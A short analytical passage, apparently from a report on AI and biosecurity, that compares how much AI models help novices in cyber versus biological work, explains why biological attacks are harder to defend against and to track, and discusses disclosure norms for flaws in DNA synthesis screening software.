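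The cyber uplift studies mostly concern work that a model can do entirely by itself. The nearest equivalent in biology is the computer-based tests, where novices became about four times as accurate. In the laboratory, the estimated improvement was 1.4-fold. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but applying hacking results directly to biology would probably overestimate how much AI helped novices in 2025. The difference could shrink if machines take over more of the manual work. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not hold for models connected to laboratory automation tools.

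Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices in a day, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and people have to go and get it. Victims of a cyberattack can also restore their computers from a backup, which has no equivalent for people killed by a disease. Biological attacks may therefore be more dangerous even if they are rarer, because a society has less chance to recover from the first one that succeeds.

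Investigators record so many computer intrusions that an increase shows up within months, as it did in autumn 2026. Biological attacks have been too rare to reveal a trend, so forecasts depend on small trials, old weapons programmes and judgements about motive. We could infer little from seeing no increase in biological attacks, because the number of people able to carry one out could rise sharply without anyone noticing until one of them attacked.

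The customs of software disclosure apply only partly to biology. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a flaw in that software can be fixed like any other. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, thinks it would be worrying if someone published such a flaw before a fix existed, or gave the developer an impossible deadline. Millett expects it to be much harder to agree on what finders should do instead, and wants a safe system for reporting flaws. Even a good system would cover only weaknesses that somebody can repair, and when the dangerous knowledge concerns the human body, there is no vendor to tell first.
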